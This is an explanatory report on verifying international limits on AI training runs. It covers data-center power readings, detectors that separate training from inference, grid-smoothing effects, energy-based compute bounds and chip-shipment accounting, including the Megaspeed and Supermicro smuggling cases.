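In the simulation, the inference site turned away about 3% of requests at 60% average use and 15% at 80%, so a company that serves only live users has a reason to keep some capacity spare. Its power use will therefore usually show some daily rhythm, unless its users are spread around the world. If the rhythm is missing, the site is probably running something else too. An hourly chart cannot show whether that is training or batch inference, though variations from second to second may reveal more.

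Hourly readings also give a poor estimate of how many chips a site has. Even with every server in use, the simulated sites reached only 73% and 80% of their rated power. An analyst who assumed that a fully occupied site draws its full rating would wrongly conclude that about a quarter or a fifth of the racks were empty.

Outsiders can rarely get these readings. The utility and the grid operator have them but treat them as the customer's private data. In its public charts, ERCOT merges categories with fewer than five customers so that nobody can work out a single customer's load. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could get another state's grid data through espionage or install its own devices to measure activity on the grid.

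### Factories with similar loads

On an hourly chart of power use, a steady industrial load could look like a large AI site doing a training run. An aluminum smelter, for example, can draw hundreds of megawatts day and night, because the molten metal in its cells solidifies if the power is off for more than a few hours.

Connection records don't always show whether a large customer is a data center or another industrial user. Wang (2025), in *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*, reports that data centers made up 72.9% of the capacity in the Texas queue in December 2025, cryptocurrency mines 8.8%, and projects combining the two 1.2%. The remaining 17%, almost 40 GW, was for hydrogen production and other industry. Among the proposed grid upgrades listed in ERCOT's *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026), two are identified as being for ammonia plants, but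 three others refer only to a "large load" or "large load additions". A guess that an unnamed large customer is a data center will usually be right in Texas, but could usually be wrong in a region of smelters and chemical works.

Satellite images can distinguish a data center from most other large users of power. A smelter has long halls and deliveries of ore, and an ammonia plant has storage tanks and pipes. A data center receives almost nothing by truck once it is finished. A chip factory is harder to rule out because it is also a large, clean building with heavy cooling and nearly constant power demand.

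A factory can also obscure a real data center's power use. If both use the same substation, a measurement there shows only their combined load. If the data center opened as the factory closed, the total might not change.

### Where the records are not public

Access to most of these records depends on local rules. Epoch AI notes that permit publication varies between local governments in the United States and even more between countries. In much of China, outside analysts have neither the air permits nor the connection records that helped at American sites. Some documents are available, such as the local announcement that helped Epoch AI date a building at Huawei's Horinger campus, but analysts can't count on finding one for every site.

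Without connection requests or permits, analysts mainly lose early warning. These records can reveal a planned data center before anyone clears the land, whereas a satellite can show only what builders have started. Analysts also lose the independent check on size that they had at Abilene.

National statistics are too coarse to fill the gap. Wasil and colleagues mention that economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. That method works for a whole economy, but the three operating buildings at Horinger would use only about 2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at full load, or 0.02% of China's total of roughly 10,000.

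Openness has limits in Texas too. Abbott's letter ordering the audit alleged that some data centers had failed to comply with a state survey of their water and power use, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). If companies don't answer their own regulator's questions, missing data from a foreign site is weak evidence of a hidden training run. Even if the United States and China both complied fully with an agreement, American analysts would still have more unexplained sites than Chinese analysts would, because American permits are easier to read from abroad.

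## Telling training from inference by power draw

The most distinctive sign of a large training run is that its power draw rises and falls about once a second, a pattern that hourly readings average out. In 2026, three studies reported that finer measurements can separate training from inference, with success rates of 96% or more in their tests. All three methods need a sensor at the data center or readings from the chips themselves, so a state could hardly use them without the other side's cooperation. None of the studies covered a whole working data center. Lawful work can produce the same pattern, and systems that companies install to protect the grid can remove it from a real training run.

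### The once-a-second rhythm

A large training run repeats a short cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In the forward pass, each chip calculates the model's output for its own share of the data. In the backward pass, it calculates how each parameter should change to improve that output. The chips then exchange and combine these results so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. No chip can start the next iteration until the slowest one has finished.

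Chips use much more power when calculating than when exchanging results. They all switch between the two together, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls with each iteration, a rhythm called the iteration cadence. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cadence with calculation filling 55–80% of each cycle and power dropping by about 30% during the exchange.

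The drop can be much deeper. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to smooth such swings, reports a nearly instant drop of 80% for an H100. At that rate, the power draw of 50,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each would swing between 35 MW and 7 MW. The depth depends partly on how much of the exchange a developer can run while the chips are still calculating.

Inference has no such shared rhythm. A company that serves a chatbot runs many copies of the model side by side, and each copy continually takes on new requests and drops finished ones, so the copies' fluctuations partly cancel out. The combined swing of N chips grows in proportion to N when they move in step, but only to the square root of N when they fluctuate independently. If each of 10,000 chips swings by 200 watts, the total swing is 2 MW for chips in step and about 20 kW for independent ones.

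Evidence from real facilities agrees with this account. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that large training runs cause repeated power fluctuations across a whole facility, while inference does not cause similar ones. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which the synchronized peaks of training left only about 3% of available power unused, compared with about 21% for inference.

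### Sensors on single chips

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power use as close to the chip as an outsider could. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100, and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. They recorded each model during inference and during three kinds of training.

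They then taught a program to decide whether the chip was doing AI work and, if so, whether that work was training. In tests, it correctly classified 97% of the recordings from models it had not learned from. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so a slower probe may be enough.

The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip rewrites the model's parameters at the end of an iteration. Power briefly dips during the update because the chip is mostly moving data in and out of memory. This dip is different from the rhythm in a cluster's power draw, which comes from chips exchanging results with each other and so doesn't occur in a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp made detection easier by arranging the work so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A run with long iterations would need longer recordings to ensure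 this.

Because the probe belongs to the inspector, the inspector doesn't have to trust the operator's software. But someone has to install the probe inside the server and probably keep watch over it. A large site has tens of thousands of chips, so inspectors could realistically cover only a sample.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) avoided the probe by using information that Nvidia chips already collect. Once a second, they read nine quantities, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200, using up to eight chips at a time. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy, and with more than 99% accuracy on types of chip that it had not learned from.

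The classifier's false-alarm rate was 3.06%. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so at that rate a chip doing lawful work would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The errors are probably not spread evenly. A few unusual workloads may cause most of them, in which case compliant chips running those workloads would trigger the classifier constantly and the rest almost never would. Rahman and Tajdari point out that an inspector can reduce false alarms by requiring more certainty before flagging a chip, but would then miss more training.

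They also give a physical reason why training should be hard to mistake for inference. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much energy as only processing it. An inspector with only a power meter can't use this ratio directly, because the meter doesn't show how much text the chips have processed.

The method's main weakness is that the readings reach the inspector through the operator's machines. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if special hardware protects the readings from tampering, and nobody has deployed such hardware yet.

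### A meter on the power supply

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a sensor in a more practical position, an off-chip meter that the inspector owns and installs on the data center's power supply. The meter measures only the combined draw of all the equipment, so the details of any one chip are lost, but the iteration cadence should remain visible because the chips share it.

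Finding the cadence is harder than looking for a peak at one frequency, because the rhythm of a real run drifts. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every iteration for anything from seconds to hours. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar, which physicists also use to search for gravitational waves. It follows a faint tone as the pitch wanders:

1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
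2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (Hz).
3. Give each frequency a score for how far it stands out from the median of its frame.
4. Find the path through the frames that collects the highest total score, subtracting a penalty whenever the path moves to another frequency.

The final result is an average over the frames:

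V = (sum of scores along the best path − sum of penalties) / number of frames

A training run produces a strong line that moves slowly, so a path can follow it with few penalties for jumping. Inference produces scattered fluctuations, so a path that follows them has to keep jumping and collects more penalties. In one example, simulated inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

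Kimpson and colleagues chose a 1% false-alarm rate, setting that threshold so that 1% of simulated windows from compliant sites would exceed it. At this setting, the tracker detected every training run whose cadence was steady or typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of those with the largest drift they tried. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence but only 23% at a drift of 0.4 Hz.

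The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Existing equipment may well be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Meta uses to manage power at a 150 MW AI data center. That system reads even critical equipment at most once every three seconds.

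Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power readings in their study because companies rarely release measurements from whole facilities. For training, they used a model by Ko and Zhu, who based it on published measurements and say it resembles real power traces. The inference simulation has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves from descriptions of how serving software schedules requests and have not compared it with measurements. If real inference is more regular than simulated inference, more than 1% of compliant windows would trigger the tracker. An inspector could instead set the threshold from a site's own readings, but would first need another way to confirm that the site was not training when those readings were taken.

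Even a true 1% rate would be a nuisance at a site under constant watch. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a compliant site would exceed the threshold about three times a day. To prevent this, the researchers combine the windows. For each one, they calculate p, the share of simulated compliant windows that score at least as high, and convert it into a factor:

factor = 1 / (2√p)

They multiply the factors as the windows come in and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.71, and a window at the 1% threshold multiplies it by 5. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, this rule raised three false alarms.

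Multiplying the factors removes random errors but makes persistent ones worse. If a lawful activity reached the 1% threshold in every window, the product would pass 1,000 after five windows, or 25 minutes.

All three research teams also tested whether operators could disguise training. Detection stayed high against most attempts but fell sharply against a few.

### Lawful work that looks like training

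Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model. For this test, they summarized each power trace with several measurements, including the tracker's score, and tried three methods of classifying the trace from those measurements. With the false-alarm rate for ordinary inference set at 1%, all three methods misclassified each load as training in at least 97% of 200 traces. The table's examples of lawful activity are plausible cases, not ones from the study.

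| Simulated load | What happens | Lawful activity that might resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded updates | The chips carry out full training iterations but throw away every change to the model | A speed test of new hardware |
| Gradients only | The chips calculate how the parameters should change but leave them as they are | Research into how a finished model works |
| Repeating non-AI calculation | The chips alternate between high and low power as in training | A scientific simulation that exchanges results at every step |
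| Power-controller cycle | Power-management equipment raises and lowers the draw every 2.5 seconds | A badly tuned controller |
| Periodic requests | Inference requests arrive in bursts about once a second | Software that sends requests on a timer |

The test's design largely guaranteed these high scores. The researchers simulated the discarded-update load exactly as they simulated real training, and they made the gradients-only load and the non-AI calculation by altering that simulation slightly. The test therefore shows what can't be learned from a power trace, but it doesn't measure how often compliant data centers would cause an alarm. A more precise meter would not help distinguish activities that draw power in exactly the same way, because any detector would flag them equally often.

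Real hardware can produce at least one of these rhythms. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, Kimpson and colleagues found an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz caused by the chip's power management. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the chip was idle or under constant load. It would probably matter less in a large cluster, because each chip's controller works independently. Across 10,000 chips, the combined oscillation would be only about 100 times as large as one chip's, while the combined power swings from a training run would be 10,000 times as large.

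Gravitational-wave researchers deal with a similar problem by listing the frequencies that their own instruments produce and discarding signals that match. An inspector could make such a list for each data center, but would need access to its equipment.

Some inference may also be regular enough to be mistaken for training. Before a model can answer, it has to process the user's prompt, and some operators use separate servers for this. Prompt processing uses the chip's arithmetic units heavily, as training does, whereas the speed of generating an answer depends mostly on memory. Under steady demand, the separate servers may repeat much the same calculation. Bulk evaluation, in which a developer runs a model through a large set of test questions, could create a similar cycle. Kimpson and colleagues name both as possible causes of false alarms, but their simulation included neither.

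A later experiment on a real chip suggests that the concern about prompt processing is justified. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from an H200. One mistook 2.4% of the prompt-processing windows for training, while the other, which had been trained on a larger set of recordings, mistook all of them. An inspector could not have foreseen this difference from the classifiers' published accuracy. A classifier trained on Kimpson's own recordings of prompt processing mistook only 4% of the windows, so the errors seem to depend on which recordings a classifier was trained on.

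Kimpson's own method checks whether a chip is doing work that the operator has declared, not whether it is training. The inspector first records the current in the chip's power cable during each declared kind of work. A monitor then flags any work that looks different. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for most of that time. Only 28 minutes were inference. They passed without an alarm, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of six false alarms an hour.

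The method also raises alarms when someone innocently leaves an activity out of the reference recordings. When Kimpson left out prompt processing, the monitor flagged all of it. When the recordings covered only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. When the references were recorded within about four minutes of a single run, the monitor flagged an average of 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An alarm means the chip did something unlike its declared work, which could be a scientific calculation that someone forgot to report.

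### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a form of training that consists largely of inference. Developers use it after a model's initial training, often to improve its reasoning. *RollPacker* (2025) divides it into three stages. The model generates several answers to each of many problems, other software scores the answers, and the chips then use the scores to update the model's parameters. The updated model has to generate new answers before the next update.

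Generating answers takes from about half to nearly all of the time spent on reinforcement learning. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured 49% for an ordinary workload and 58% for one with longer reasoning. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found at least 50% even for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. *History Rhymes* (2025) allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) and found 84% for a model learning to write code and 91% for one learning mathematics. With a maximum of 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95%.

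These figures may be somewhat high, since most come from papers that propose ways to speed up generation, and a speedup looks more valuable in cases where generation is slow. They are also shares of time, and the shares of electricity could differ because chips draw less power while they wait.

The length of each cycle is also a problem for a detector that looks for a rhythm of about once a second. *SortedRL* (2026) puts one round of generation at 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. If a full cycle takes 20 minutes and generation fills 85% of it, scoring and updating together take the other three minutes, and at least two of every four five-minute windows would contain only inference. The once-a-second rhythm might appear during the updates, but Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate reinforcement learning. If a developer generates answers and updates the model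 at the same time on different chips, the meter will show a constant mixture of the two.

An inspector might look for the slower cycle instead. Power should fall toward the end of each round of generation, as chips that have finished wait for the longest answers. In *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the round. But bulk evaluation also ends with a few long answers and many idle chips. A detector tuned to recognize reinforcement learning by this pattern would probably raise more false alarms about ordinary inference.

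An agreement's drafters would also have to decide whether operations spent generating answers count toward the training limit. Under a cap of 10^26 operations, a run that uses 6 × 10^25 for updates and 9 × 10^25 for generation would comply if only the updates counted, but break the agreement if both did. Two states could read the same rule differently in good faith, and each might then see the other as cheating.

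### Smoothing to protect the grid

A large, ordinary training run may show no regular swings in power at the meter, because operators have begun to smooth their power draw to protect the grid. According to Nvidia, power plants can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Repeated swings are also dangerous if their frequency matches one at which the grid naturally oscillates. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the body responsible for North American grid reliability has raised this concern.

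Operators may soon have to limit oscillations in their power draw. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes recommendations that would make such limits a condition of connecting to the grid. According to *EasyRider*, some new data center projects have already failed to get approval because of the instability that training can cause.

Meta smooths the power draw with software. Its 150 MW site has 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and a program runs meaningless calculations on them whenever they would otherwise be waiting for data. The program stops when the real work needs the chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that the program completely removed the training-related pulses from a large cluster's power draw and slowed the real work by less than 3%. That Meta had pulses to remove is also good evidence that they occur in practice.

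Other companies have taken similar steps. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, warns that the swings keep getting larger. Nvidia's GB200 can keep its power draw above a set minimum and limit how quickly it changes. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* explains that the next generation of racks also stores energy to even out demand. The power supply proposed in *EasyRider* would spread abrupt changes over 30 seconds or more, long enough to erase a once-per-second rhythm.

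Oracle smooths power spikes with its own software instead of relying on the built-in features, partly because it could install the software quickly on machines it already had. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the service life of the built-in features in some newer Nvidia racks at only one to two years.

Smoothing makes a steady power draw much weaker evidence that a site is not training. A company may install it to satisfy the local utility, so its presence is no sign of bad faith. Kimpson and colleagues considered partial smoothing but did not model energy storage large enough to flatten the load entirely. They suggest placing a second meter between the storage and the chips, where the rhythm would still be visible. That works if the storage serves a whole building or row of racks, but if it sits inside each rack, the inspector needs sensors much closer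 to the chips.

Smoothing could also cause false alarms under Kimpson's method of comparing a chip with its declared work. If an operator turned on the smoothing software after the inspectors made their reference recordings, the same lawful inference might no longer match those recordings.

### Why energy does not fix the amount of computation

Finding the iteration cadence would not show whether a run had exceeded a training limit. A lawful run of 9 × 10^25 operations and an unlawful one of 1.1 × 10^26 could have the same rhythm. Total energy use seems a better guide, since every operation takes some energy and meters record energy reliably. The relationship is simple:

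energy used = (number of operations × energy per operation) + overhead

Overhead is what the equipment draws regardless of the calculations. The meter measures only the total on the left, so an inspector needs to know the energy per operation to work out the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the energy per operation varies on an A100.

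| What varies | Highest energy per operation relative to the lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 times |
| The values that the chip multiplies | 1.88 times |
| Voltage, which changes with clock speed | About 1.5 times (an estimate, not a measurement) |
| Where the chip keeps the data | 1.04 times |

Number format affects the energy per operation most, because shorter numbers need less circuitry. The values also matter, because transistors use energy when they switch, and multiplying zeros switches few of them. At the extremes, an operation took 19.5 trillionths of a joule with 32-bit numbers and 0.786 trillionths with 8-bit zeros. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power between 1.8 × 10^17 and 4.6 × 10^18 operations.

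Real training lies well inside that range, because a model learns nothing from multiplying zeros. But even among 16-bit calculations, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two. It also depends on the chip, and Ardestani and colleagues found that a GB200 delivers twice as much performance per watt as an H100. The earlier estimate that an 8-bit run of 10^26 operations takes about 35 gigawatt-hours therefore applies only to H100s at typical efficiency. At a site like Meta's, an inspector would also have to allow for smoothing software, which can make each chip draw nearly 800 watts for calculations that contribute nothing to a model.

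Kimpson and colleagues used their measurements to calculate how much undeclared computation could be consistent with an energy record. They express this amount as a fraction of the chip's capacity, which is the maximum number of operations it could have performed in the declared number format over the same period. For an A100 with a declared 16-bit workload, the worst-case bound is 1.16. The fraction can exceed 1 because the undeclared computation could use 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

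The bound of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favorable value at the same time. In the most extreme pair of real runs that used the same total energy, one run performed extra operations equal to 0.41 of capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. At either figure, an honest operator could not use an electricity bill to prove compliance.

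If inspectors could repeat the declared work on their own hardware, and also knew the clock speed of the operator's chips and where the chips' data was stored, the bound would fall to 0.34. It would fall to 0.071 if they could also assume that any undeclared work resembled the calculations of a real language model, and to 0.059 if they could further assume that the chip had its data loaded throughout, and so never drew as little power as a cold one. However, inspectors do not yet have a practical way to verify a chip's clock speed, and without that, repeating the work would leave the bound at about 1.

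Even 5.9% of a big site's capacity is a large amount of computation. At peak speed, Huawei's three operating buildings at Horinger could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 16-bit operations in a year. If the A100 figures also applied to Huawei's chips, which nobody has tested, 5.9% of that capacity would be about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, more than a cap of 10^26 operations would allow for a single training run.

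## Checking chip shipment records

Chip records can point to computing capacity that nobody has located, whereas cooling and power records describe sites that an analyst has already found. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and their shipments to data centers leave invoices and customs forms. An analyst can add up the chips that a country should have, subtract those at known sites, and ask where the rest are. Chips may be unaccounted for because of lawful delays, poor records, or smuggling.

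### How chip accounting works

The calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

unaccounted chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips − chips seen at known sites

Suppose a country starts the year with 200,000 AI chips, makes 100,000, imports 150,000, exports 20,000 and scraps 10,000. It should end the year with 420,000. If observers can find only 380,000 at known data centers, 40,000 are unaccounted for. But if each total could be off by 10%, an error of about 57,000 chips in the difference between them would be unsurprising, so there might be no missing chips.

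Real totals can be less certain than that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have made chips equal to 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 560,000 to 1.1 million. That interval spans more than six times the capacity of Huawei's operating buildings at Horinger. The estimate also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. Only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity has been located in satellite images, so an analyst who subtracted only those sites from the total would find more than half of it unaccounted for.

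Differences in units can also create a gap. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a speech by a Chinese official who put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). If the official meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If he meant 8-bit operations, it equals only 0.8 million. An observer who wrongly assumed 8-bit operations would think China had left out about half its chips.

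### What each record leaves out

Nvidia's sales records are the natural place to start because the company has an estimated 90% of the AI chip market. But many of its chips go to server makers, which build them into machines and sell those to other companies. According to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), Nvidia has repeatedly said that it cannot see where hardware goes after it leaves authorized channels. If so, the company would not have much evidence for or against smuggling, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years insisting that there was no evidence of it (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

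Server makers know who placed an order only if the buyer tells the truth. In one American case, Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo told The Wire China that the buyer had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. The original order is also a poor guide to the number of chips smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 chips, about a quarter of the order, that probably reached China according to the plea deal.

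Customs records show that goods crossed a border, but not necessarily where they ended up. In March 2025, when Singapore was investigating servers that had gone to Malaysia, its home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said he did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination (Fortune, 2025). Tom's Hardware notes that individual chips are also harder to trace when they are shipped inside complete servers.

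C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or fewer than 600 chips at the Lenovo order's price of roughly $23,000 each. Criminal cases from the same years involve far more chips, so the trade records that outsiders can search probably show only a small part of the traffic.

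Inspections by the seller are better evidence, because someone has seen the hardware. But an inspection shows only what was there that day, and its purpose may not be to enforce export rules. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. According to Epoch AI, the order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment had been properly installed.

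Nvidia plans to verify the location of chips held by cloud companies outside the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but perhaps not Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait.

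Combining these records requires governments to share them. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore asked for information about the American server maker Supermicro in 2025 and has received little. Governments also have different laws. The city-state's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, explains that Singapore does not enforce other states' unilateral export controls, so its police were looking for false declarations under Singaporean law. The police could finish their inquiry without finding out where every chip went.

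### The gap at Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, with Alibaba and other Chinese companies among its customers. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves a gap of about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

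A gap of this size would matter under a training limit. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the missing chips are B200s. On that assumption, the missing chips would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, more than the operating buildings at Horinger have. Running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 13 days. If all the missing chips were H100s, this would take 29 days.

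Smuggling is one possible explanation among several.

| Explanation | How it could produce the gap | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Someone sent the chips on to China | Matching serial numbers found in China |
| Transit | The chips had cleared customs but not yet reached a data center | Delivery records |
| Storage | The chips were in a warehouse, waiting for racks or power | A check of the warehouse |
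| Resale | Megaspeed had sold them to another lawful owner | Invoices and the buyer's own inventory |
| Counting dates | Nvidia made its count before the last deliveries | The dates of visits and imports |
| Double counting | The same chips entered both Malaysia and Indonesia | Serial numbers in both countries' records |

Double counting is possible because the import figure combines Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator. Nobody has reported that it happened.

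The dates could explain a large part of the gap. Nvidia says it chose to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found later imports. At Megaspeed's average of about $34,000 a chip, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive models. If all of them arrived after Nvidia's count but before Bloomberg's cutoff in November, they would account for almost half the gap. Deliveries after June do not prove that Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed, since Megaspeed also buys from a server maker.

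Transit, storage and counting dates become less plausible explanations as time passes, because chips that were in a warehouse in November 2025 should have been running a year later. A second count would therefore be a good test. On November 12, 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

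Four days after Megaspeed's announcement, the US Commerce and Justice Departments published an account of their inquiry, which Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) summarizes. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The two departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether any did.

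AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean officials also inspected Megaspeed in person in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. In February 2026, Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offense, but they are still investigating the company. Malaysia's trade ministry has denied clearing Megaspeed. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that, as part of routine monitoring, officials visited data centers used by the company's Malaysian affiliate.

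On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, so any sale of American technology to the company requires a license. The department cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other firms are or will become involved in diverting chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). That is a judgment about risk, not a finding that 50,000 chips went to China. The blacklisting also followed weeks of public pressure from members of Congress and the Treasury Secretary, so it is weak evidence that investigators had discovered anything new.

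More direct evidence may have appeared a week later, when a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips was reported at a site in Shanghai linked to Megaspeed. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that the server maker Gigabyte identified the rack as a licensed sample shipped to Malaysia in late 2025. Nobody has confirmed how it reached China. Such a rack holds 72 chips, about 0.14% of the gap.

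Two governments with police powers and access to Nvidia's records have investigated Megaspeed, one since 2024 and the other since early 2025, but neither has publicly established where the missing chips are. A foreign observer with only the customs data would have known much less. If Malaysia and Indonesia had joined an agreement and honestly declared the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found, that observer could have accused them of hiding 50,000 more.

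### The Supermicro indictment

American prosecutors have a much stronger case about servers made by Supermicro, because it rests on more than subtraction. In March 2026, they charged three people associated with the company, including its cofounder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They did not charge Supermicro itself. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

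The indictment alleges that the Southeast Asian company that bought the servers lacked the capacity to store or use so many, a mismatch like the one at Megaspeed. But prosecutors also describe how brokers moved the servers onward, and they allege that the defendants deceived inspectors. This buyer and Megaspeed appear to be different companies, according to Epoch AI.

Even here, the amount that reached China is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly lists only $510 million worth of servers as sent there, all in April and May 2025, although it alleges that most of the rest also went to China. Epoch AI's model therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The range starts at zero for Megaspeed, where the evidence comes from journalists rather than an indictment.

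One of the three defendants, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, so no jury has yet considered the evidence against him.

### Estimates of smuggling into China

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time and about a third of China's. Epoch AI combined two methods, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China.

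For the estimate based on diversion, Epoch AI listed publicly alleged cases, which together come to about 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up 89% of that total. Epoch AI then corrected for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

smuggled chips = (alleged chips × share that really reached China) / detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggled chips that journalists or authorities have found out about. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% and a 90% interval from 10% to 80%, though a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%. Lowering the assumed rate from 80% to 10% raises the estimated total eightfold. If 130,000 of the alleged H100e reached China, which is roughly what Epoch AI's medians imply, the true total would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 520,000 at 25%, and 1.3 million at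 10%.

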